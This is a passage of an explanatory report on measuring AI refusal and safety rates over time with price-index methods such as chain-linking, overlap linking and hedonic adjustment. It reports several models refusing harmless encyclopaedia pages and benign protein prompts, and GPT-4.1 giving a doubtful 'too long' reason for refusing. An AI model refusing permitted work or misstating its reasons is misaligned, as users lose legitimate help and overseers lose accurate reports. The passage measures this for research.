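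These are encyclopaedia articles, so nearly every refusal is arguably an over-refusal and average rates are low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek and the moderation endpoint in between. But the OpenAI models' refusal rates on some topics rose sharply without any announcement from the company. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% of them, and about a week later GPT-4.1 reached 30%.

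With ten pages to a topic, though, 20% is only two pages. For GPT-5 they were "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues saw the problem and gave some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, and it never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". If the model had always refused "Abortion" 88% of the time, a regular round would have missed it only about one time in eight, so the researchers' conclusion that refusals on this subject increased seems reasonable. But GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, and the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal of that page. Trying each page once every two weeks is not enough to date a change with much confidence.

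The evidence for the Israel shift is weaker. There were no repeat runs, and the 18 August round covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 items, so it may not have included some of the relevant pages.

AI Watchman is good at finding changes that deserve a closer look, but it can't explain them. The only evidence about causes is timing. Dai and colleagues point to the Gaza ceasefire talks in the first case and, in the second, to a Texas bill against mailing abortion medication, which legislators passed on 3 September. GPT-5's round had finished the day before, though the debate was already in the news. If OpenAI had tightened its policy on Israel, GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint might have shown the change too, but neither did. The researchers call their explanations speculation and accept that chance or an unrelated update could be responsible.

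Incomplete rounds also make comparisons difficult elsewhere in the data. DeepSeek's English refusal rate stayed between 2.5% and 2.6% for five rounds, then jumped to 4.7% on 29 August in a round that covered only 1,480 items. A matched comparison has to match the prompts as well as the models, so the operator would need to recalculate the earlier rounds on the same 1,480 items before interpreting the jump.

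It is also unclear how much of the GPT-4.1 series concerns safety. In 69.8% of its refusals, the model gave page length as a reason. Dai and colleagues doubt this was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

### Choosing a successor

When a washing machine disappears from a shop, the price collector looks for a substitute that matches it on the features buyers pay for, such as capacity. If the match is close, the statistical office treats the whole difference in price as a price change. If it isn't, the office has to estimate what the difference in quality is worth, or use the overlap method. The closest match is often another old machine that will also disappear within months, so collectors may do better with a popular newer one that is slightly less similar.

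For a dashboard, the equivalent of the shelf is the model line, a sequence of models in which each release replaces the last in the same role. A workable rule might be:

1. Take the replacement that the provider names in its retirement notice, if it sits in the same price band and accepts the same kinds of input.
2. Otherwise, take the same provider's closest model in price and intended use.
3. If nothing is close, end the line.

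The operator should match the successor to the old model by role, never by behaviour. Choosing the successor whose refusal rate is nearest to the old model's would remove the change the indicator is meant to measure. The operator should also write down the selection rule before testing any candidates, because otherwise it is too easy to choose the one that gives a pleasing trend.

The date of the switch also matters. If 40% of users had moved from Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3% of harmless prompts, to Opus 4.7, which refused 76.6%, the average refusal rate across users would be 50.6%. Switching on either the release date or the retirement date would not capture that rate.

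### Three versions of Claude Opus

The Opus comparison is also the best available example of how to test a replacement statistically. The repeated attempts at each prompt gave Weidener and colleagues 703 complete sets of three responses, one from each version. They first used Cochran's Q, a test of whether several versions differ on the same items, and found a clear difference (Q = 212.43). Then they compared the versions in pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores every trial where the two versions agree. If *b* is the number of trials that only the later version refused, and *c* the number that only the earlier one refused, the statistic is

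$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

| Comparison | Only later version refused (*b*) | Only earlier version refused (*c*) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 4.6 and 4.7 | 112 | 1 | 107.08 |

The first result is about what chance would produce, but the second is far outside that range. The second figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because five attempts at the same prompt aren't independent. But the majority votes alone, with 23 new refusals and no reversals, are enough to rule out chance as a plausible explanation. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about once in four million times.

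Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were harmless, and 8 of those asked for a protein that binds to an ordinary human target. Weidener and colleagues describe the change, which cut Youden's J by 65%, as a loss of calibration with no gain in safety. The loss of calibration is well supported, but the lack of a safety gain is less certain, because refusals in the highest-risk group were already at 100% and so the test could not show an improvement. Opus 4.7 might resist disguised requests better, which the study didn't test.

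The result also doesn't show that the model itself changed. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 fell under the same reason code, which looks more like a few standard templates than case-by-case reasoning. The researchers therefore attribute the refusals to the access path, meaning everything between the request and the reply, including any filters. The jump at 4.7 could come from a stricter filter that Anthropic attached to that version. Whether the model or a filter changed makes no difference to someone using the API, but it would matter to anyone who reaches the same model through another company with different filters.

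All three versions were also tested in May 2026. That keeps the grader and settings constant, but it measures Opus 4.5 as Anthropic served it that month, which may not be how it behaved at release.

### When the match is poor

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* shows how much can depend on which replacements an operator accepts. These are the overall shares of prompts that drew harmful answers, from the table that agrees with the study's summary:

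| Older model | Newer model | Older | Newer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 |

The average change across the four pairs is +1.5 points, which is close to zero. But Pixtral Large is a bigger class of model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni is a different type of product from Qwen VL Plus. A strict replacement rule would probably exclude both pairs, which would raise the average to +9 points.

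The group of annotators rating the answers also changed, from 17 people in the first phase to 12 in the second. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* fits a statistical model to the ratings, in which the standard error is about 0.06 for comparisons of GPT-4o with another first-phase model and about 0.24 for comparisons with a second-phase model. Comparisons between generations, which are the purpose of the study, are therefore about four times less precise than comparisons within a generation. Having the second group re-rate a sample of the old answers would have helped.

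Sometimes a model has more than one successor. Suppose a model that refuses 70% of harmful prompts is replaced by a budget version that refuses 60% and a premium version that refuses 80%. The recorded refusal rate falls by 10 points if the operator follows the budget version and rises by 10 if the operator follows the premium one. If three quarters of the old model's users move to the budget version and the rest move to the premium one, the average weighted by users is 65%, a fall of 5 points, and that is probably the figure most readers want.

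The same method applies in reverse when lines merge. If two equally popular models with rates of 60% and 80% are replaced by one with a rate of 74%, their combined line rises by 4 points, from 70% to 74%. Following only the first model would show a rise of 14 points, and following only the second would show a fall of 6. It can be hard to tell which models have merged into which. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers systems called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but Abraham and Bucknall found that it doesn't identify which dated snapshot in the API corresponds to the tested system.

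A price change is easier to overlook because the name stays the same. If a new release costs three times as much as the last, many customers will move to a cheaper model, and the line will no longer describe what they use. The operator could decide in advance to end the line and start a new one if the price rises beyond a set limit, such as a doubling.

### Access to retired models

A model sometimes remains available from another host after its provider retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Bedrock also kept one of Cohere's models for eleven months after Cohere had retired it. An operator can use this extra time to finish a comparison, though the other host may apply different filters or run the model at lower numerical precision. Some hosts,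 such as Groq, automatically send requests for certain old models to newer ones, so a careless operator could record the newer model's results under the old model's name.

The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. Someone who has noted the hash can confirm years later that the model is identical to the one they tested.

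Continued research access to closed models would let operators do three things that are now impossible. They could run new prompts on old models to find out whether a new prompt set is harder than the last. They could test old models for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of when those models were current. They could also settle disputes about old results by repeating the test. Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights makes this possible in principle, but weights alone wouldn't be enough to repeat the Opus comparison. If the refusals came from a filter, Anthropic would need to have kept the filter too.

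Until such access exists, operators can use the notice period before a retirement to run a large reserve of unpublished prompts on the old model, several times each, and store every response in full. This needn't be expensive. A full round of AI Watchman cost Dai and colleagues about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. With the stored responses, operators can rescore the old model using a later grader and compare it with newer models, but only on prompts in the reserve.

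## How does chain-linking join periods with different models, and when does it mislead?

A matched-model comparison works only while the old models last. Anyone who tries to compare 2026 with 2029 this way will probably find that no hosted model is available in both years. Most models are available in at least two adjacent periods, though, and chain-linking uses this to build a long series out of short comparisons. The operator takes the models tested in both of two adjacent periods, averages their changes, and adds the result (a link) to a running total:

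$$L_t=L_{t-1}+\frac{1}{|K_t|}\sum_{m\in K_t}\left(R_{m,t}-R_{m,t-1}\right),\qquad L_1=0$$

*K* is again the set of models present in both periods. Suppose services A to D carry on into a third period, in which B has closed and a newcomer, E, refuses 85% of harmful prompts:

| Service | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – | – |
| B | 70% | 74% | – |
| C | 50% | 54% | 57% |
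| D | – | 40% | 45% |
| E | – | – | 85% |
| **Plain average** | **70%** | **56%** | **62%** |
| **Chain** | **0** | **+4** | **+8** |

The first link is the average of B's and C's changes (+4 and +4), and the second is the average of C's and D's (+3 and +5). If C closed next, no service from the first period would be left, but the chain could continue through D and E.

The +8 is a sum of changes, not a refusal rate. Adding it to the first period's 70% gives 78%, which is not the average refusal rate of any set of services that existed at the same time. An operator should therefore present a chain as percentage points gained or lost since the first period.

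### Which period's weights to use

The links above count every model equally. If the operator wants to weight by usage there is a further choice to make, because usage differs between the two periods in each link. Price statisticians have four standard answers. Writing *p* for prices, *q* for quantities and *s* for shares of spending, with 0 and 1 for the earlier and later period, they are

$$P_L=\frac{\sum p_1q_0}{\sum p_0q_0},\qquad P_P=\frac{\sum p_1q_1}{\sum p_0q_1},\qquad P_F=\sqrt{P_L\,P_P},\qquad P_T=\prod\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{(s_0+s_1)/2}$$

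The Laspeyres index (*L*) compares the cost of the earlier period's shopping basket at both dates, and the Paasche index (*P*) does the same for the later period's basket. The Fisher index (*F*) is the geometric mean of the two, and the Törnqvist index (*T*) weights each price change by the product's average share of spending. Diewert and Shimizu write that Laspeyres and Paasche are equally plausible but generally give different results, and that the main theories of index numbers all support using Fisher or Törnqvist.

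The same choice on a dashboard looks like this. One model's refusal rate rises by 10 points and another's falls by 2, while the first model's share of usage drops from 80% to 50%. The earlier weights give a link of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = +7.6, and the later weights give +4. Averaging the weights gives +5.8. (With differences in place of ratios, the Fisher and Törnqvist answers are the same, halfway between the other two.)

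### Ratios, points and log-odds

All four price formulas use ratios, which suit prices because a price can double from any starting point, whereas a refusal rate of 60% can't double because it can't exceed 100%. Ratios also give different results depending on whether the operator counts refusals or answers. If a model goes from refusing 2% of prompts to refusing 4%, its refusal rate has doubled, while its answer rate has fallen by only about 2%, from 98% to 96%.

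This matters when the operator averages several models. Suppose a second model goes from refusing 80% of prompts to refusing 40%. The first model's refusal rate has doubled and the second's has halved, so the geometric average of the two ratios is 1, meaning no change. But the same calculation on the share of prompts answered gives an increase of 71%, so the operator could report either figure from the same responses.

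Log-odds avoid this because swapping refusals for answers only changes the sign. The log-odds of a rate *r* are ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)). When the refusal rate goes from 2% to 4%, the log-odds change by +0.71 for refusals and −0.71 for answers. For the second model the changes are −1.79 and +1.79, so the average across the two models is −0.54 for refusals and +0.54 for answers.

Percentage points are symmetrical too (the average is −19 for refusals and +19 for answers), so symmetry is no reason to prefer log-odds. The main reason is how log-odds treat changes near 0% and 100%. A rise in the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 99% halves the number of harmful answers. Log-odds count this as a step of 0.70, against 0.04 for a rise from 50% to 51%, while percentage points count the two as equal. Someone worried about a determined attacker may prefer log-odds, but points are better for adding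 up how many refusals users meet.

Log-odds, however, are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the Claude Opus models that refused every prompt in the highest-risk group have no finite log-odds for that group. The usual fix is to add half a response to each count, but then a model that refuses 100 prompts out of 100 scores 5.3 and one that refuses 20 out of 20 scores 3.7, only because the second was given fewer prompts. The scale also magnifies noise near the limits. At 98% on a set of 100 prompts, one changed response can move the log-odds by 0.7. For most dashboards, percentage points are probably the safer choice for the main series unless the prompt set is large.

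### How a chain drifts

Suppose model A refuses 50% of harmful prompts in each of four periods. Model B refuses 50% in the first period and 80% in the second. An outage leaves it untested in the third, and it refuses 50% again in the fourth.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 80% | – | 50% |
| **Chain** | **0** | **+15** | **+15** | **+15** |

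Both models end where they began, but the chain ends 15 points higher. The first link counts half of B's 30-point rise. B falls back while it is missing, so the next two links include only A's change, which is zero. The error is permanent because every later link builds on the +15.

If the operator had tested B in period 3, there would have been no drift. With equal weights and the same models throughout, each model's changes add up to its total change, so going from period 1 to period 3 through period 2 gives the same result as comparing 1 and 3 directly. Price statisticians call this property circularity. Diewert and Shimizu note that the Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist indices all lack it because their weights change from link to link.

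Changing weights can cause drift even when every product is present in every period. Diewert and Shimizu give an example in which a shop halves the price of one product for a single period. Sales jump from 10 units to 5,000, drop to 1 because shoppers have stocked up, then return to 10. A second product's price and sales stay constant. All prices and quantities end where they started, yet the chained Laspeyres index is up 87%, the chained Paasche is down 49%, and even the chained Fisher and Törnqvist are down 2% and 3%.

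Something similar could happen to a usage-weighted safety index. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of harmful prompts. One provider relaxes its model for a month, so that it refuses only 40%, and the model's share of harmful prompts rises from 10% to 90%. The provider then restores the old behaviour, and the share falls to 1%. With the earlier period's weights, the two links are 0.1 × (−40) = −4 points and 0.9 × 40 = +36 points, which take the index from 80% to 112%. With averaged weights, the links are −20 and +18.2 points, so the chain ends only 1.8 points below the true rate of 80%.

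Measurement error also builds up in a chain. For the earlier model with ten borderline prompts, chance alone gave monthly changes a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the standard deviation of a link that averages five such models is about 1 point. If the same five models stay in the set for two years, the errors in successive links mostly cancel and the total is still uncertain by about 1 point. But if every link uses five different models, the errors are independent and the uncertainty after 24 links is about 4.9 points. The true links for snapshots are close to zero, so a chain of short-lived snapshots would move up and down by several points by chance alone, and people would see trends in it.

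### Using all the periods at once

The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, draft guidance for statisticians who compile consumer price indices, recommends estimating a temporarily missing price from similar items, then comparing the real price with that estimate once the item returns. In the example, A didn't change in period 3, so the estimate for B stays at 80%. When B returns to 50%, the last link is −15, and the chain becomes 0, 15, 15, 0.

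The more general remedy is a multilateral method, which compares all the periods together instead of two at a time. One of these is the time-product-dummy method, which fits a single equation to every observation:

$$y_{it}=a_i+d_t+e_{it}$$

Here *y* is model *i*'s refusal rate in period *t*, *a* is a fixed level for each model, and *d* is the change since period 1 that all models share. The error *e* is whatever is left over. The operator sets *d* to zero in period 1 and chooses the other values to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. ("Dummy" is the statistical term for a variable that is 1 for a particular model or period and 0 otherwise.)

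The fitted levels are 45% for A and 55% for B, because B averages 10 points more than A over the three periods that include both. The effects for periods 1 to 4 are 0, 15, 5 and 0 points. In period 2 the two models average 65%, 15 points above the 50% average of their fitted levels. In period 4 they average 50%, so the effect is 0. In period 3 only A is present, at 50%, which is 5 points above its fitted level.

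The drift has gone, but the 5 for period 3 is uncertain. A's refusal rate never changed, and B's rate in that period is unknown. If B was still refusing 80%, the right figure is 15, and if it had already gone back to 50%, the right figure is zero. The 5 is an estimate based on B's behaviour in the other periods. At the time, the estimate would have been 7.5, because new data change the estimates for past periods.

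The other main multilateral method is GEKS, which takes its name from the statisticians Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. It measures the change between two periods by every available route and averages the results:

$$G_{1,t}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T}\left(\Delta_{1,r}+\Delta_{r,t}\right)$$

*T* is the number of periods, and each Δ is an ordinary matched-model comparison between two of them. There are four routes for calculating the change from period 1 to period 2, one through each period. The routes through periods 1, 2 and 4 each give +15. The route through period 3 gives zero, because A is then the only model available for both steps. The average is 11.25, and the complete series is 0, 11.25, 3.75, 0.

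GEKS also gives the correct final figure, but its figure for period 2 is too low. The operator tested both models in that period, and the average change was 15. The GEKS figure is lower because the route through period 3 counts as much as the others, even though it rests on one model. Diewert and Shimizu warn about this weakness where products turn over quickly, since two distant periods may share only a few products. The problem is worse for hosted AI models, because periods two or three years apart may share none, and then they can't be compared directly. The time-product-dummy method needs only an unbroken path of shared models from one period to another, so it suits a dashboard better.

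### What price statisticians found

Scanner data, the records that shops and households produce by scanning barcodes, made chain drift much harder to ignore. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011), in *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, studied 19 supermarket categories. Choosing between weekly, monthly and quarterly data altered the measured price change by up to 29.73% for chained Fisher and Törnqvist indexes, and by up to 46,463.71% for less robust chained indexes. Drift persisted with monthly data and, in some cases, with quarterly data. Testing models more often can therefore make a chained series worse.

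The largest comparison of methods is *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025), which uses purchases by a panel of about 30,000 British households a year from 2012 to 2019. The chained monthly Törnqvist index for groceries and household supplies fell by 16%, which is not believable for that period, and in ten of the 178 categories it fell by more than half. The GEKS version of the same index rose by 2.5%.

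Comparing each month directly with the first gave nearly the same answer as GEKS, but the comparison covered a shrinking share of spending. By the final month, only 32% of spending went on products that the panel had also bought in the first. Fox and colleagues also tried chaining each month to whichever earlier month had the most similar prices. This helped only a little, partly because the most similar month was often the one just before.

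Statistical offices don't like revising published figures, so they apply GEKS to a moving window of recent months and splice the results together, which lets some drift back in. With a 25-month window the typical drift was small, about 1.3 points over the eight years. Fox and colleagues found that the main factor behind differences in drift between categories was churn, the arrival and departure of products. Each extra percentage point of annual churn went with about 0.17 points more drift, whereas price promotions and seasonal pricing made no clear difference. All the factors together explained only about 13% of the variation. AI dashboards could be prone to larger drift, because their models may last little more than a year and so churn would be high.

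Drift in electronic goods has a different cause, which may be closer to the AI case. In *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?* (2024), Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler compared chained and time-product-dummy indices for six products sold in the United States from 2011 to 2020:

| Product | Chained Törnqvist, % a year | Time-product-dummy, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −26.9 | −17.5 |
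| Notebook computers | −15.7 | −7.6 |
| Desktop computers | −11.6 | −5.7 |
| Tablets | −16.7 | −13.8 |
| Dot matrix printers | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Calculators | 0.0 | +1.2 |

A new television starts out expensive and its share of sales grows, then both its price and its share decline until it leaves the market. Its share therefore rises while its price is above its lifetime average and falls while its price is below it, which makes the chained index drop faster than the other index. Printers and calculators don't follow this pattern, and the gap between their two indexes is small. AI services also gain users after launch, then lose them to a successor. If a service's refusal rate tends to move in one direction as it ages, a usage-weighted chain could drift in the same way.

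The size of the drift in that table depends on using the time-product-dummy index as the standard. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler rejected GEKS as the standard because its indirect comparisons are themselves short chains, which can mix changes in quality with changes in price. Kurtzon (2025), in *Combining Hedonic with Multilateral Indexes for Turnover and Chain Drift*, notes more generally that no index is known to be free of bias, and that the others would be unnecessary if one were.

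Kurtzon uses a drift test that needs no outside standard. After the last period, the statistician adds a link straight back to the first, and a chain without drift should then return to its starting value. For A and B, the closing link from period 4 to period 1 is zero, so the total stays at +15, all of it drift. The test is easy to run on a dashboard if some models are present in both the first and last periods. With few such models the closing link is unreliable, and with none the test can't be run.

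Kurtzon also found that, for 14 kinds of grocery and drugstore goods, drift often got worse as the window grew beyond a few months and began to shrink only once the window was longer than about two years. An operator who re-estimates a series from the last twelve months of data may therefore not remove the drift.

### What the overlap method assumes

All of these methods treat a new product in much the same way. It joins the index at whatever level it has, and only its later changes count. The Statistics Bureau of Japan illustrates this approach, called the overlap method, with two products. Product A costs ¥120 in the first month and ¥130 in the second, when its replacement, product B, is also on sale for ¥160. In the third month, B costs ¥165. The bureau divides 130 by 160 to get 0.8125, then multiplies B's new price by that ratio. The index therefore rises from ¥130 to ¥134.06, or 3.1%,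 and the method treats the ¥30 gap between the products as a difference in quality.

There is some reason to believe this for prices. When both products are on sale together and people still pay ¥30 more for B, B is presumably worth about ¥30 more to them. If it weren't, they would buy A until the gap closed. The IMF guidance notes that this argument often fails even for prices. A shop may sell an improved model at the old price, or discount the old one to clear space. The month of the switch also matters a great deal, because the price gap in that month becomes the permanent measure of the difference in quality.

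Refusal rates have no such mechanism. Nobody pays for a model in refusals, and no competition between buyers pushes the gap between two models towards the difference in their worth. Suppose an old model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and its successor refuses 60%:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 90% | – |
| Successor | – | 60% | 60% |
| **Overlap linking** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
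| **Direct comparison** | **0** | **0** | **−30** |

The first link uses the old model and the second uses the successor. Neither model changes, so the chain stays at zero while people who moved from one to the other lose a third of their protection. A chain can therefore completely miss a decline or an improvement in safety that comes with new releases. Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions of Claude Opus in the same month, which is an ideal overlap. Overlap linking would still have recorded no change at the point where refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled.

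Price indexes have a milder form of this problem. GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a study in which product replacements had a disproportionate effect on the American index. The study attributed this to manufacturers tending to raise prices when they bring out a new product and retailers tending to discount the old one. If price changes are concentrated at the moment of replacement, a method that ignores replacements will miss many of them. The problem is worse for model snapshots, because nearly all the change in behaviour happens when one snapshot replaces another.

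The assumption can also produce a trend when the average refusal rate is constant. Suppose one service opens each year and each closes after two years. Each refuses 50% of harmful prompts in its first year and 70% in its second, after its provider has fixed the worst gaps. Every year then has one service at 50% and one at 70%, so the average stays at 60%. But the only service present in two adjacent years is the one that has just improved, so each link adds 20 points, and after five links the chain has risen by 100 points.

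A multilateral method doesn't solve this. The time-product-dummy equation fits these data perfectly and gives the same +20 a year, because each pair of adjacent years shares exactly one service. GEKS can't compare years further apart, because no service lasts that long. Working in log-odds would keep the converted figure below 100%, but the figure would still climb towards 100%. The remedy is to count the drop from 70% to 50% each time a new service replaces an old one.

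### When to link and when to compare directly

Linking and direct comparison can use the same overlap data. They differ only in that linking removes the gap from the series, while direct comparison leaves it in.

For prices, the IMF allows direct comparison only between items that are "essentially the same". Taken literally, this would rule out comparing any two AI models. For a dashboard, the models need to share a role, as successive models in a line do, because their behaviour is what is being studied. If a successor takes over the old model's users and tasks, those users experience the gap between the two models' results, so it belongs in the series, unlike a gap that exists only because the operator changed the sample.

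| What happened | Treatment of the gap |
|---|---|
| A provider replaces a model in the same role | Compare directly |
| The operator adds an existing model it had never tested | Link |
| The operator drops a model that people still use | Link |
| A model misses a period and comes back | Compare with its last result |
| A new product has no predecessor | Link, and show its own rate separately |

In the example of services A to D, if D was already on the market in period 1 but the operator hadn't tested it, linking correctly gives a change of +4. If D is the replacement for A, its change is 40 − 90 = −50, and the average over the three lines is (−50 + 4 + 4)/3 = −14. This equals the change in the plain average, as it does whenever each departing model has exactly one successor and all models count equally.

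Linking is harder when a model is retired before it and its successor have been measured in the same period. The worst response is to start the successor at the old model's last value. The IMF guidance calls the equivalent practice for prices "particularly pernicious", because a computer routine can do it automatically without anyone noticing, and says that statisticians should not use it. Dropping the old model and averaging the rest assumes that the missing change was like the changes in the surviving models, which are zero if those models are fixed snapshots. If four models out of ten are replaced by successors whose refusal rates are 30 points lower, and the other six are unchanged snapshots, the true average across all ten falls by 12 points, but the average of the six survivors doesn't change.

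The guidance describes a better option called class-mean imputation. Statisticians estimate the missing change from other replacements and exclude continuing products, because prices behave differently when a new version comes out. In the example, an operator with overlap tests for two of the four replacements could apply their average change to the other two. This is still a guess, and a poor one if both tested pairs come from a single developer, but it is based on the same kind of event as the missing changes.

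New products with no predecessor are a problem for either approach. In the IMF's example, buyers benefited as soon as they could use zip fasteners instead of buttons, but an index that links the zip in only once it has two prices will never record that benefit. Similarly, a new kind of AI service that refuses almost nothing would have no effect on a chained safety index when it was added, and none afterwards unless its refusal rate changed, however many people used it.

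## Should the indicator be adjusted for how capable the models are?

Hedonic adjustment falls between linking and direct comparison. A statistician uses regression to estimate how much of the price gap between an old product and its replacement is associated with measured differences between them, and removes only that part. On a safety dashboard, the obvious difference to measure is capability, meaning how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The adjusted indicator would then compare new models with old ones of equal capability.

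### Computers and the cost of living

Suppose a shop sells computers with 8, 16 and 32 gigabytes of memory for £400, £500 and £600, so each doubling of memory adds £100. The shop then replaces the 8-gigabyte machine with a 16-gigabyte one at £480. The shelf price has risen by £80, but a 16-gigabyte machine used to cost £500, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by £20. A real hedonic regression makes the same adjustment for many characteristics at once, usually using the logarithm of the price.

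The best-known case for the method is the Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate's Finance Committee. It estimated that the US consumer price index would overstate rises in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Because the government raises pensions and tax thresholds in line with the index, ten years of such an error would add about $148 billion to the deficit in 2006, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate cited in the report.

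The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, had five ways of dealing with a replaced product. It could compare old and new directly, drop the product, link the two over a period when both were sold, adjust for what the improvements had cost to make, or use a hedonic regression, a method it then applied only to clothing. The Commission thought the other four methods missed a lot of improvement, above all in personal computers, where it estimated the bias at 15% a year. It recommended regressions for products whose models change quickly. It said regressions need not be too slow for a monthly index, because statisticians can estimate the coefficients from past data and apply them to each new model as it arrives.

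Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, found a difference of about the size the Commission had in mind. Between 1995 and 1999 the hedonic index for personal computers fell by 15% to 19% a year, while matched-model indexes hardly moved. About 85% of computers went off sale within a year, and these tended to be the ones that newer machines had made obsolete. The matched-model indexes covered only the computers that stayed on sale, so they left out the largest falls in value.

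Pakes is also careful about what a hedonic index measures. The hedonic function *h(x)* is the average price of products with characteristics *x*, which equals their average cost of production plus the average markup. The coefficient on memory is therefore neither what memory costs to make nor what buyers think it is worth. It can change whenever a competitor enters the market, and it needn't even be positive for a feature that everybody likes. The predicted prices are still useful. For someone who bought a product with characteristics *x*₁ in the first period, the adjustment is

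$$h_2(x_1)-h_1(x_1)$$

With this much extra income, the buyer could get the same kind of product again, and might find something better for the money. The extra income is therefore at least enough to compensate for the change in prices, so the index is an upper limit on the rise in the cost of living. This argument works only if the old kind of product, or something close to it, is still on sale.

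Critics of quality adjustment have worried most about judgement. Somebody has to choose which characteristics count, and guess where there are no data. The Boskin Commission had almost no published evidence on food, so it suggested that a better choice in supermarkets might be worth 10%, or 20% for fruit and vegetables. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought the Bureau was already overstating quality improvements by as much as the Commission thought it was understating them. Robert Gordon, a member of the Commission, later reviewed the criticisms and put the remaining bias at about 0.65 percentage points a year, taking into account changes the Bureau had announced by then. Even for computers, specialists disagree about the direction of the error. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* warns that hedonic methods may exaggerate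 the fall in prices when software can't yet use all of a new machine's power. It also cites the opposite argument, that characteristics missing from the regression make the index fall too little.

Taking the choice away from experts makes the method harder to inspect. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, worried about "judgment biases" and used neural networks to turn the photographs and descriptions of clothes on Amazon into about 2,000 numbers per item. These numbers predicted 80% to 90% of the variation in price, but nobody can tell from 2,000 unlabelled numbers what "quality" the index has held constant. The hedonic index also fell more slowly than a matched-model index, by 0.98% a year compared with 3.12%, which is the opposite of the result for computers.

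### The regression and its arithmetic

The version that suits a dashboard best is the time-dummy regression, which fits one equation to all models and periods:

$$y_{it}=\alpha+\beta\,\theta_i+\delta_t+e_{it}$$

Here *y* is model *i*'s result in period *t*, such as its log-odds of refusing harmful prompts, and *θ* is its capability. The coefficient *β* is the difference in *y* associated with one extra unit of capability, and *δ* is the change since the first period with capability held constant. This equation uses capability in place of the fixed level that each model had in the time-product-dummy equation. A new model therefore affects the indicator from the first period in which it appears, and the indicator can change even if every model is an unchanging snapshot.

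Suppose an operator tests three models in each of two periods, with capability in standard deviations and results in log-odds:

| Capability | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.15 | – |
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| 2 | – | 1.95 |
| **Mean result** | **1.40** | **1.70** |
| **Mean capability** | **0** | **1** |

Within each period, results are 0.25 higher in log-odds for each additional standard deviation of capability, so *β* is 0.25. Between the periods, the mean result rises by 0.30 and mean capability by 1 standard deviation, so the adjusted rise is 0.30 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.05. Where both columns have a model of equal capability, their results also differ by 0.05. The refusal rate rises from about 80% (log-odds of 1.40) to about 85% (1.70) before the adjustment and to about 81% (1.45) after it, so the adjustment removes most of the improvement.

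This subtraction always works, because a regression with a separate effect for each period has errors that average zero within each period. Taking one period's averages from the next gives

$$\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}=(\bar y_t-\bar y_{t-1})-\beta\,(\bar\theta_t-\bar\theta_{t-1})$$

The adjusted change is the change in the mean result, minus the coefficient times the change in mean capability. A reader with those three numbers can check the adjustment by hand.

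### What happened when an economist tried it on AI prices

The closest tested case concerns AI prices, not safety behaviour. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. The prices are per token (a word or part of one) and cover only text and code. To measure capability, Zhu fitted a statistical model from educational testing to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Ten of the benchmarks had scores from both older and newer models, so Zhu used them as anchors to place the generations on one scale. About 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate.

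Zhu compared two matched-model indices with two hedonic ones. The main hedonic index refits the time-dummy regression in rolling windows of 13 months and adds the latest monthly change from each window to the series. This lets the price of capability vary, which proved necessary, since the coefficient roughly halved between the first window and the last. From January 2025 to July 2026 the results were:

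| | Annual change in log price |
|---|---|
| Average list price of the models on sale | +0.07 |
| Adjustment for rising capability | −0.58 |
| **Hedonic index** | **−0.51** |
| **Matched-model indices** | **−0.07** |

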